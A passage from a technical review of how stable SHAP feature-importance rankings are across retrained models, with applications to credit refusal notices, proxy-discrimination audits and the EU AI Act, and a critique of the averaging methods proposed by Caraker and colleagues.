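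An independent study found that features with near-zero importance can make a ranking noisy while the top features stay fairly steady. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) predicted whether medical shipments went by air or by surface transport. They used 5,964 records and 47 features, 43 of them yes-or-no indicators, mostly for the destination country. They trained each model 100 times, each time on a new split of the data, and ranked the features by SHAP in the first 20 fits.

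| Model | Rank correlation, all 47 features | Overlap of top-five lists |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and random forest | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.80 and 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | |
| Baseline neural network | | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two five-feature lists that share four features score 0.67. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the lower rank correlation of the tree models to the many features with almost no importance. Counting unstable pairs over all 47 features would weight those features as heavily as the leading ones, so the tree models would look less stable than they are for someone who reads only the top of the list.

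### Noise from the SHAP calculation

On the Wisconsin data, feature rankings from neural networks were almost as unstable as those from permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 networks and found that 380 feature pairs (87%) were unstable. Worst perimeter and worst area swapped order in 8 of the 20 fits, no more often than in XGBoost. The networks' extra instability therefore came from other pairs, and at least 79 of the 380 must have combined features from different groups.

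Some of the change in rankings could have come from the SHAP calculation. For the networks, Caraker and colleagues used KernelSHAP, a general-purpose program that estimates SHAP values from a random sample of background rows. As a control, they ran it 20 times on one trained network with a new background sample each time, so any change in the ranking had to come from the estimation.

| What varied | Unstable pairs of 435 | Mean flip rate as reported |
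|---|---|---|
| Background sample, 50 rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background sample, 200 rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| Network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Worst perimeter and worst area never swapped in the control, which is good evidence that sampling noise explains little of the networks' instability. The control's main weakness is that it used a single network, and a network whose features had closer scores would have shown more noise. The control also doesn't establish Caraker and colleagues' conclusion that the random starting weights caused the remaining variation. They report that each seed also drew a new split of the data, so some of that variation may come from the data.

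The control fits the pattern Hwang and colleagues found, in which retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling the background on their two small datasets and less on their two large ones.

On one of the large datasets, with records of 45,000 borrowers, two SHAP runs on the same neural network and the same person ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing background rows that matched the full data more closely reduced this to 32.0%. On the two small datasets, the leading feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs with the same type of network.

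The scores themselves hardly changed. Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between the two sets of SHAP values and compared it with a benchmark based on random scores. Rounded to the nearest percent, 0% of the comparisons exceeded the benchmark, even where the top three features often changed. They attribute the changes in ranking to many features having nearly equal scores, so that a small shift is enough to reorder them. Nearly equal scores also make features swap ranks when the model is refitted.

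An explanation can also be stable across runs and still differ from the intended one. Replacing the random background rows with a few cluster averages made repeated runs agree much better. But on the borrower data, 78–90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full background by more than the benchmark allowed. The cluster averages describe a different population of stand-in values, so SHAP computes a slightly different quantity.

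Hwang and colleagues explain individual predictions, while the Wisconsin rankings average over many rows. A stable ranking for the whole dataset doesn't guarantee a stable explanation for any one case. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, with 1,000 words as features. Only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold, but the top word was unstable in 60% of the individual posts.

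### The survey of 77 datasets

To estimate how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each with different seeds, using a random 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns for each tree. They looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models reversed the usual order of at least one such pair (a minority share above 10%).

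| Number of features | Datasets | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

In the survey by Caraker and colleagues, a dataset counts as unstable even if the only features that swap are ranked 29th and 30th. The survey therefore didn't measure how often the top feature changes, although their paper opens by saying that retraining with a different seed changes the "most important feature" in 68% of datasets.

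The paper also describes 68% as a "conservative lower bound" and puts the true figure at 75–85%, arguing that 20 models often miss an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 60% in one place and 32% in another. Both numbers are correct, but the first applies to a pair with a true minority share of 15% and the second to a pair with a true share of 10%.

The argument leaves out false alarms. The survey flags a dataset if any pair passes the threshold, so each additional pair makes it more likely that a stable pair will pass by chance.

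| True minority share of every pair | Chance of flagging one pair | Chance of flagging at least one of 30 independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 19% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 90% |
| 10% | 32% | over 99.9% |

A dataset with 30 pairs that each reverse in only 5% of fits has no pair above the threshold, but the survey would classify it as unstable about nine times out of ten. Pairs in a real dataset share features and are not independent, which lowers this chance, but 20 features form 190 pairs, so a dataset can easily have more than 30 correlated ones. The survey's error can therefore go in either direction, and 68% is not a lower bound. The reported confidence interval of 56% to 77% covers only the choice of datasets, not this error.

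False alarms would also make the unstable share rise with the number of features, as it does in the survey. Real swaps would have the same effect, since a dataset with more correlated pairs is more likely to contain at least one that truly swaps. Neither explanation requires individual pairs to be less stable in datasets with more features. Reporting the proportion of correlated pairs that pass the threshold in each dataset would remove this problem. Another option is to use ten of the models to pick out suspicious pairs, then count those pairs' reversals in the other ten.

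The survey probably understates the problem in one respect, because only the seed seems to have varied between the models, and training on new data would have produced more reversals. But the result also depends on the sampling settings, and with XGBoost's defaults the same survey should have found no unstable datasets.

Caraker and colleagues tested two other sets of settings on eight of the datasets. Five datasets were unstable with the original settings, four with more and deeper trees, and six with shallow trees and a high learning rate. Four were unstable under all three. The differences are too small to show which settings are more stable.

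The survey has no comparison group of uncorrelated pairs, so it can't show that correlation causes the reversals. Some other measurements suggest that uncorrelated pairs would often have been flagged too. In the German Credit data, for instance, Caraker and colleagues grouped features at a correlation of only 0.3, and 47 of the 190 feature pairs were still unstable. Reversals among pairs with correlations below, say, 0.1 could be counted in the same 77 datasets without fitting new models. To isolate the effect of correlation, the comparison would also have to match pairs on how close their average scores are.

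### Rankings that mostly hold

Some rankings hardly change between seeds. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average rank correlations of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks trained on data from elite football. As the simulations showed, neighbouring features can still swap freely at a correlation of 0.99, but features cannot move far up or down the list. Collinear features can also keep their order. In a set of LendingClub loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pair among the correlated features.

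The choice of importance score also affects stability. *Local MDI+* (2025) trained five random forests with different seeds on each of several datasets and recorded which features ranked highest for each row. Its score, designed for tree models, selected fewer distinct features across the five forests than the alternatives. This counts as greater stability, but a score can also achieve it by ranking the same features highly regardless of what each forest has learned.

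Changing the type of model can alter the top-ranked features more than refitting does. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's SHAP scores over the 20 fits and compared the six models. The full rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, but the top-five lists had an average overlap of only 0.44. The boosted trees and the random forest each reproduced their own top five much more consistently across refits, so refitting either one would have shown little about how much the top five depended on the choice of model.

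## Credit decisions and audits that rely on a ranking

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. If the lender finds those reasons by ranking SHAP scores, the reasons it gives can change when two collinear features swap places in the ranking.

### What a refusal notice must contain

Lenders' duty to explain their credit decisions comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the duty to 1976 amendments that aimed to discourage discrimination by requiring these explanations.

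*Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must include any that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't require a fixed number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

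The commentary doesn't require lenders to list the reasons in order of importance. If a notice gives four reasons, a change in the ranking therefore affects its substance only when a different feature enters the top four, as happens when the fourth and fifth features swap places.

Lenders may also choose how to select the reasons. One accepted method finds the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. Another uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for income and 30 for debt:

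| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for debt | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 35 | 42 | Income (15 against 12) |
| Applicants who just passed | 28 | 40 | Debt (10 against 8) |

The main reason changes even though the model and the applicant stay the same, and both reasons comply. For a linear model, the comparison with all applicants ranks the factors in the same order as marginal SHAP, if SHAP uses those applicants as its reference data.

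*Navigating Disagreement* reports that the rules are interpreted as requiring the stated reasons to be accurate about the model that made the decision. This makes conditional SHAP risky for notices, because it can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Averaging importance over 25 fits has a similar problem if only one of those models made the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest using such an average to tell the applicant that income and debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors", and they call the result compliant. But if the deployed model ignores debt-to-income ratio, the notice cites a factor that the system didn't score.

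### Three credit datasets

Caraker and colleagues looked for pairs of features with unstable rankings in three lending datasets. In German Credit, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features, they found that job type and telephone ownership had a flip rate of 40% across five fits. If the flip rate is the share of fits with the less common order, two of the five fits reversed the usual ranking. If it is the share of pairs of fits that disagree, only one did. Either way, five fits are too few for a reliable estimate. A pair of features that reverses in 10% of fits would still reverse at least twice in five fits about 8% of the time.

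This swap would probably matter little to most applicants, since neither feature is among the four most important, which are checking account status (a score of 0.87), loan duration (0.44), credit amount (0.43) and purpose (0.35). Duration and amount are nearly tied and are more likely than the swapped pair to appear on a notice, but the case study doesn't report how often their order flips.

The Taiwanese data cover credit card defaults, with 23 features and a sample of 10,000 from 30,000 customers. Six features are monthly bill amounts, and correlations between features reach 0.95. The reported flip rate for the bills from months 5 and 6 is 16%. Caraker and colleagues describe this as the rate that remains after averaging 25 models, but 16% is 4 out of 25, so it may be the minority share among the individual fits, in which case the flip rate would be 28%. They also say that a quick test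 on a single model flagged four of ten pairs as unstable because their test statistics were above 1.96, but by their own rule a value that high indicates a stable pair.

If two monthly bills swap places in the ranking, the wording of a notice changes more than its meaning. A swap between income and debt ratio could matter more, because an applicant might respond to a notice about income by looking for better-paid work and to one about debt ratio by paying off a loan.

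The third dataset has 32,581 loans, which Caraker and colleagues identify as LendingClub data. The correlated pairs are age and length of credit history (0.86), loan amount and loan as a share of income (0.58), and interest rate and a previous default (0.50). No pair was unstable, and every pair's test statistic was above 36. With 25 fits, this means the gap in importance was more than seven times the noise, so Cantelli's inequality limits the minority share to 2%. Age had about three times the importance of credit history, so their order was clear despite the 0.86 correlation.

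*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), an independent case study, compared SHAP values across repeated model runs on credit card default data. It also found that stability varies between features, and that a variable's consistency was related to its importance. A single stability figure for a whole credit model therefore may not show how stable the ranking is near the cutoff for a notice.

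### Income and debt ratio: half the time or 8%

Caraker and colleagues open their paper with a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which they say typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85. They call the reason on a notice "a coin flip" because, across 20 fits, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and debt-to-income ratio first the other half.

Their own synthetic test gave a much lower rate. They generated 10,000 applicants whose income, debt ratio, credit score and years in employment depended on a hidden creditworthiness factor, and trained 25 XGBoost models. Income and debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks in only 8% of fits. This appears to be the share of fits with the less common order, because the figure for another pair of features in the same test is 12%, which is 3 of 25 fits and can't be the share of pairs of fits that disagree.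 Two fits would then disagree about the order of income and debt ratio 15% of the time. Income and credit score never swapped, despite a correlation of 0.98.

The coin flip in the opening example therefore depends on the two features being almost equally important, which the example assumes without evidence. The paper's other figures don't support it either. Across models, 20% of refusal reasons changed at a correlation of 0.3, none at 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% at 0.9.

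### A simulation of refused applicants

Caraker and colleagues trained 25 XGBoost models for a simulated lender with 10,000 applications. Five of the eight features were forms of income (salary, bonus, overtime, commission and equity) with a correlation of 0.7. The top reason for refusal differed between models for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, and the top two reasons varied for 71.8%. The most common swap, between salary and bonus, affected 10.8%.

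The 43.2% seems to count every applicant for whom at least one of the 25 models disagreed with the others about the top reason, so it is probably not the chance that one retraining changes an applicant's top reason. If each fit has a 2% chance of giving an applicant an unusual top reason, at least one of 25 fits will do so about 40% of the time, but any two fits will disagree only about 4% of the time. The share of model pairs that disagree, averaged over applicants, would show how often one retraining changes the top reason.

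At the same correlation of 0.7, the paper's other figures show no change in refusal reasons. The simulation has five competing forms of income, which gives more opportunities for a swap, and the two results may count changes differently. It is also unclear whether all 25 models refused the same 6,602 people, and someone whom half the models would have accepted has a more serious complaint than an unstable reason.

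Notices depend on scores for one applicant, whereas the rankings in the three datasets average over many. Individual rankings can be more stable, on average, than the overall ranking, although Caraker and colleagues argue that they are at least as unstable. Suppose half of all fits have coefficients of 1.1 and 0.9 for two standardized features, and the other half have 0.9 and 1.1. The overall order then flips half the time. An applicant with values of −2 and −1 gets contributions of −2.2 and −0.9 from one kind of fit and −1.8 and −1.1 from the other, so the first feature always ranks first. No applicant's order can flip more than half the time, so this applicant brings the average flip rate below the overall rate. The opposite happened in the newsgroup experiment described earlier.

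### Three questions a ranking may answer

Whether a flip is a problem depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Example of someone who asks it | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model use? | A refused applicant | The model that made the decision |
| What do models from this process tend to use? | A bank that retrains every quarter | Many fits, on resampled or new data |
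| What drives the outcome? | A lender designing help for borrowers in difficulty | An experiment, or data plus causal assumptions |

A change in the ranking after retraining doesn't make the reason originally given to an applicant wrong. If last month's model relied on income and this month's relies on debt ratio, two people refused a month apart may correctly get different reasons. They may still feel that the lender treated them arbitrarily, but that complaint is about the lender's choice of model.

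The bank's answer is incomplete without the flip rate, which is the share of fits in which the features' order reverses. If that share is 40%, the ranking from one fit is a poor guide to the ranking in the next.

Neither one model nor an average of many can show what drives repayment without further assumptions. For example, debt ratio is debt payments divided by income, so a raise automatically lowers it. An importance score computed by changing income or debt ratio while holding the other fixed therefore doesn't describe what happens when a borrower gets a raise.

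### Are proxy audits coin flips?

A model can discriminate through a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a protected attribute, as postcode can for race. Caraker and colleagues consider an auditor who computes SHAP scores for one model and flags the proxy if it ranks above another feature, such as income. They state as a theorem that if the two features are collinear and similarly important, the audit flags the proxy half the time, and two audits disagree half the time. They conclude that SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable under collinearity".

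The two audits in this theorem examine different fits. Two auditors who use the same method and reference data on the same deployed model will get the same scores, apart from variation caused by any random sampling in the SHAP program. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a fixed pipeline and seed give a reproducible ranking, but they still list auditing among the situations where rankings change.

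Auditors can rank the same model's features differently if they use different data. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, ranked features on 30 random subsamples of 200 test cases. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match. W was 0.99 for XGBoost but 0.50 for a recurrent neural network with 431 features. With 30 rankings, a W of 0.50 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs of subsamples. Larger samples and a shared reference set would reduce this disagreement.

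The theorem's condition on importance is too weak to support its conclusion. For an audit of one model, the condition allows any gap smaller than the noise multiplied by a critical value. If that value is 1.96, a gap of 1.9 times the noise meets the condition. With normally distributed scores, 97% of fits then give the same order, and two audits disagree less than 6% of the time. A probability of one half requires equal importance, and there is little reason to expect postcode and income to be equally important.

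Caraker and colleagues give an example in which postcode ranks third in one fit and eighth in another, and say that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed rather than on the model's "actual reliance" on the attribute. But the seed can change what the model relies on. If the second model relies less on postcode, both audits are right about their own models. It would be a mistake to draw a conclusion about the lender's whole training process from one model, and the warning about flips is justified in that case.

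Averaging importance scores over many retrained models is one remedy for unstable rankings, but an audit based on the average can misstate how much the deployed model relies on a feature. If postcode scores 1.36 and income 0.24 in the deployed model, while both average 0.8 across fits, the audit would understate that model's reliance on postcode.

Importance rank is also a poor test of discrimination. Suppose that in the three models from the beginning, 2·X1, 2·X2 and X1 + X2, X1 is a postcode index and X2 is an income index. If two racial groups differ by 0.5 on both indices, their average scores differ by 1.0 in all three models. An audit based on ranking would flag the first model and clear the second, although the disparity is the same. Comparing scores or approval rates between groups would avoid this problem, though it wouldn't show which feature the model uses.

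### Several protected attributes

Caraker and colleagues put the chance that one audit gets every order right at (1/2)^K for K protected attributes, each with an unstable proxy, or 12.5% for three attributes. This requires the comparisons to be independent, but they often share a feature. Suppose an auditor compares three proxies with income, and all four features are exchangeable. The chance that all three proxies outrank income is 1/4, because this happens whenever income comes last, and the chance that only one particular proxy outranks it is 1/12. If the comparisons were independent, both chances would be 1/8.

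The formula also applies only when one feature really is more important than the other. In that case, if the score differences are normally distributed, the audit ranks the two correctly more than half the time. When the features are equally important, the probability is exactly one half, but neither order is correct.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

The Rashomon effect also matters in lending because a lender that can choose among equally accurate models may be able to choose a fairer one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes procedural multiplicity, in which models reach similar accuracy through different internal processes, from predictive multiplicity, in which they give conflicting predictions for some people. Procedural multiplicity alone can produce a feature swap, but who gets a loan changes only when there is predictive multiplicity. *What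 Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there will often be many equally accurate ways to select applicants, some with less impact on a protected group than others.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes how lenders decide whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Common thresholds are a performance difference of one or two percentage points, a result within the current model's confidence interval, or better performance than an earlier version of the system. In the example with ρ = 0.99 and 100 test rows, the models 2·X1 and 2·X2 would easily pass a test based on statistical error. A lender could then replace one with the other for fairness reasons, which would reverse the feature ranking. Refusal notices would have to reflect the new model.

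US lenders now face less legal pressure to search for such alternatives. That pressure came largely from disparate-impact liability, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026 removing this "effects test" from Regulation B, effective July 21. The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's interpretation. NCLC, a US consumer-law organization, objects that the rule overturns a standard in place since 1977. According to KPMG, the ban on disparate treatment remains, so it can still matter whether a lender used a proxy deliberately.

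### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, such as a bank that buys a scoring system, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It covers instructions for the deployer, so it is not equivalent to the US refusal notice, which goes to the applicant.

Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable rankings are a known risk that providers must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). But in the text as of July 27, 2026, given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, point (ii) covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are describing point (iii), which covers any "known or foreseeable circumstance" of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Points (iv) and (vii) are at least as relevant, since they cover a system's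 ability to help explain its output and the information deployers need to interpret it. None of these points mentions feature rankings or retraining.

A provider whose system gives reasons for refusals would have a good case for disclosing that the reasons may change after an update. Caraker and colleagues go much further, claiming that any provider whose model has correlated features is potentially non-compliant if it doesn't disclose instability. Their own loan dataset is a counterexample, because its correlated features kept their order. They note that no regulator has reviewed their interpretation.

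These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets a start date of December 2, 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date and reports that most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still in development. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The amended provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, so a bank could keep refitting an older credit model, and changing its feature ranking, without a clear answer on whether Article 13 applies.

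## Tests of averaging, ties and grouping

An analyst whose ranking changes between fits can average the scores over many fits, declare some features tied, or score correlated features as a group. Averaging works when one feature scores higher than the other on average, though it may take hundreds of fits if the two are close. If their average scores are equal, averaging more fits won't produce an order that stays the same on new data.

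### How many fits to average

Suppose the score difference between two features has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across fits. The average of M independent fits has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only σ/√M. If the averages are roughly normal, each one reverses the order with probability

Φ(−√M × Δ/σ).

This is the earlier formula for one fit with the ratio multiplied by √M. It should be more accurate here, because averages of many fits tend towards a normal distribution even when single scores don't follow one. A minority share of 5% requires √M × Δ/σ = 1.645, so

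M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ².

| Δ/σ | Minority share, one fit | Minority share, average of 25 | Fits for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | below 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 11 |
| 0.35 | 36% | 4.0% | 23 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 23% | 121 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 40% | 1,083 |

Caraker and colleagues give the same formula and describe it as the number of fits needed for a 5% flip rate. But two independent averages that each have a 5% minority share disagree 9.5% of the time. A 5% flip rate requires about 3.8 × σ²/Δ² fits, or 169 when Δ/σ is 0.15.

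They suggest estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five fits, which is too few for close pairs. With five fits, the estimate of Δ/σ has a standard error of about 0.45, so a pair with a true ratio of 0.15 could easily have an estimated ratio of 0.6. The formula would then give eight fits instead of 121.

### Averages that share a dataset

The √M formula assumes independent fits. Models trained on the same dataset share its chance variation, so averaging them reduces only the noise from the seed. If the data contribute variance τ² and the seed contributes variance s², the average over M models has variance τ² + s²/M, which never falls below τ².

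Suppose Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and each source contributes half of the variance. The table gives the share of averages that reverse the order.

| Fits averaged | Each fit on its own dataset | All fits on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 5 | 13% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 24% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 24% |

An average can be almost perfectly repeatable on one dataset and still have about a one-in-four chance of giving the wrong order. Bootstrap samples don't solve this. The spread among their fits reflects some of the variation between datasets, but their average stays close to the original dataset's result. In the extreme case of ordinary least squares, every fit to the same dataset is identical, so averaging over seeds changes nothing.

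For an exchangeable pair, Δ is zero, and the formula gives 50% for every M. Two teams that each collect new data and average a thousand fits will still disagree half the time about which feature ranks first. Each team will see a steady order, because its average settles on the order that its dataset happens to produce.

### Why averaging doesn't produce ties

Caraker and colleagues describe averaging as a method that reports ties for symmetric features. Their proof assumes a "balanced" set of fits, in which each feature in a group leads equally often. Two features can't lead equally often in the 25 fits they recommend, because 25 is odd. With 24 fits, a 12–12 split occurs only 16% of the time, and even then the averages are equal only if the leads are equally large. In practice the averages almost always differ slightly, so sorting them produces a ranking without ties.

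The analyst needs a rule for deciding when two features are tied. They can declare a tie when the gap between the two features' average importances is small compared with its standard error, or when more than, say, 10% of single fits reverse the order of the averages. Ties under the first rule tend to disappear as the analyst adds fits, because even a tiny real gap eventually exceeds its standard error. Ties under the second rule don't, because the share of single fits that reverse the order doesn't depend on the number of fits.

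Pairwise ties can also be inconsistent. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80, and each difference has a standard error of 0.06. A ties with B and B ties with C (each pair is 1.7 standard errors apart), but A is clearly above C (3.3 standard errors), so no single list with shared places can show all three results.

### Reported results with 25 fits

Caraker and colleagues advise averaging at least 25 fits, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%. Their own results range much more widely. (In *The Attribution Impossibility* they use the name DASH for plain averaging, and not only for the full procedure described earlier.)

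| Test | One fit | Average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with 20 features, ρ = 0.9 | 48% | under 1% |
| Simulation with ten features, ρ = 0.9 | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| Test with corrupted models, before any corruption | | 7.5% |
| Breast cancer, worst perimeter and worst area | 44.8% | 29.8% |

The first result doesn't fit the formula. If two fits disagree 48% of the time, the gap-to-noise ratio is about 0.25, and two averages of 25 fits each should disagree about 18% of the time. Variation in the ratio between pairs would only raise that figure. The accompanying plot shows the coefficient of variation of the averaged scores (their standard deviation divided by their mean) falling towards 1% near 25 fits. The reported flip rate is probably this coefficient, mislabelled.

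The second result is more believable. If every pair had the same ratio, averaging 25 fits would have removed nearly all the reversals, so the remaining 3.7% probably comes from a few pairs that are almost tied. In the same experiment, resampling the SHAP calculation for a single model left the flip rate at 18.8%, as expected, because resampling reduces estimation noise but doesn't change which model the scores describe.

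The breast cancer result comes from one pool of 50 fits:

| Fits averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate as reported | 44.8% | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

The zero at 50 fits is almost certainly an artefact. A pool of 50 fits contains only one set of 50, so every draw gives the same average and therefore the same order. Overlap also affects the result at 25, because two random halves of the pool share 12.5 fits on average. At the pair's reported ratio of 0.15, an average of 50 new fits would reverse the order 14% of the time, and two such averages would give different orders 25% of the time. Caraker and colleagues calculate that this pair needs about 120 fits to bring the reversal rate down to 5%, which is incompatible with reaching zero at 50.

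They also conclude that 50 fits reveal the "true ordering", with worst perimeter (0.940) above worst area (0.901). With a ratio of 0.15, that gap is 1.06 standard errors, so the pair should be a tie by their own test.

Some of their other perfect scores may be automatic for the same reason. In the German Credit data, averaging 25 fits reduced a 40% flip rate to 0%, and in the simulated lender it made the top refusal reason stable for every applicant. If they computed only one average in each case, they had no second average to compare it with, so no change could appear.

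Greater stability doesn't guarantee a better ranking. When Caraker and colleagues replaced 20 of the 25 models with adversarial ones, the flip rate fell from 7.5% to 4.7%.

### DASH and plain seed averaging

Besides averaging, the full DASH procedure lets each tree use only 10–50% of the columns, which forces the models to rely on different members of a correlated group. It then picks up to 30 of the accurate models, choosing each one to differ as much as possible from those already picked.

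In *First-Mover Bias*, Caraker and colleagues compared DASH with training 30 models that differed only in their seeds. In the main simulation at ρ = 0.9, both had a stability of 0.977. A random choice from DASH's pool of accurate models scored 0.976, so the careful selection added almost nothing to stability there. Plain seed averaging agreed better on the top five features (0.922 against 0.863), but the difference was not statistically significant. DASH did better when the outcome was nonlinear (0.887 against 0.857).

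On real data, the stability scores were:

| Dataset | Best of 30 tuned models | Seed averaging | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the breast cancer data, which has 30 features, the rank correlation between runs rose from 0.376 to 0.925, which means that a feature typically moves 3.4 places between runs instead of 9.7. But every run used the same split of the data, so the experiment measured only the variation that comes from training, not whether new patients would give the same ranking. A random forest, which averages over independent trees by design, reached 0.922 on this dataset. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models without selecting for diversity gave 0.976, slightly better than DASH.

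When only one of two correlated features matters, averaging can also shift credit to the other. In Caraker and colleagues' two-feature simulation, described earlier, the feature with no effect received 6.8% of the credit in the best tuned model, 7.4% under seed averaging and 8.9% under DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. This is probably because DASH often makes the feature that matters unavailable to a tree, which then has to use the other one. A reader who relies on the sizes of the scores would overestimate the feature with no effect.

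The two papers by Caraker and colleagues also average in different ways. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages each model's mean absolute SHAP scores. *First-Mover Bias* averages the signed values for each row across models, then takes absolute values. Suppose a standardized feature has no real effect, and its coefficient is 0.4 in half the fits and −0.4 in the other half. The first method gives it a score of 0.32 however many fits there are, while the second gives it zero. Averaging signed values therefore removes more of the credit that is only noise.

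### When the mean is the best average

Caraker and colleagues state that no unbiased method can be more stable than the mean. They rely on the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an unbiased estimate, and take this limit to be σ²/M. That is correct for normally distributed scores, but for other distributions the limit can be lower, and a different estimate may be more stable than the mean.

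If importance scores follow a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the median of a large sample has half the variance of the mean, so an analyst would need only half as many fits to reach the same precision. For normal scores, the median needs 57% more fits than the mean. The mean is still a sensible default because no other estimate that is unbiased for every distribution with finite variance has a smaller variance.

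The analyst may also want something other than the mean. In an earlier example, the feature with the higher average ranked lower in four fits out of five. Averaging more fits makes the order of the averages more certain, but that order will still differ from the order in most single fits. An analyst who wants the most likely order in the next fit can count how many fits each feature ranks first in.

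### Testing the order of two features

The pairwise Z-test described earlier divides the gap between two averages by its standard error. Caraker and colleagues call a pair stable when Z is at least 1.96, but because Z grows with √M, the same value allows more reversals in single fits when there are more fits:

| Fits | Δ/σ when Z = 1.96 | Minority share for single fits | Z for a 5% minority share |
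|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 3.7 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 35% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 39% | 11.6 |

In the breast cancer data, they counted 168 feature pairs whose ranking reversed in more than 10% of fits. The test flagged 47 of these pairs and no others, so it missed the remaining 121.

The test helps decide whether one average is really higher than the other, but a Z of exactly 1.96 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the analyst knows nothing else about the pair, a second set of fits will reverse the order about 8% of the time, because it has its own sampling error. With only five fits, the statistic follows a t distribution, so a truly tied pair passes the 1.96 threshold 12% of the time instead of 5%, and the right threshold is 2.78. Testing many pairs produces more errors. Among 435 tied pairs, about 22 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

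The test also needs many fits to separate close pairs. Caraker and colleagues calculate that it has a two-thirds chance of detecting a gap Δ with about 5.7 × σ²/Δ² fits. When Δ/σ is 0.15, that is about 250 fits. They also prove that any test based on such fits needs a number of fits proportional to σ²/Δ².

One proposal for saving computation starts with five fits and a quick check that compares how often the trees in a single model split on each feature. The analyst trains more models, up to 25, only if the check flags a pair of features. On the breast cancer data, the check found just 27% of the unstable pairs, so a clean result is weak evidence that a ranking is stable.

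### Rankings that leave some pairs open

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) rank one feature above another only if it is more important in every model with a small enough training error. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the method with five neural networks trained on data in which two features, x1 and x2, play identical roles and have a correlation of 0.75. For one symmetric case, the average SHAP values were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, so averaging ranks x2 first. But x1 ranked above x2 in one of the five networks, which had the second-lowest test error. They therefore leave x1 and x2 unordered but keep both above a third feature, which ranked below them in all five networks.

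Unanimity among a sample of fits depends on the size of the sample. If 1% of fits reverse a pair, five fits agree 95% of the time, 50 fits 61% and 500 fits less than 1%. Laberge and colleagues avoid this by checking the entire set of good models mathematically, which they can do for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For a linear model with two standardized features and positive coefficients, their method amounts to requiring a difference between the fitted coefficients of at least

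√(2e/(1 − ρ)),

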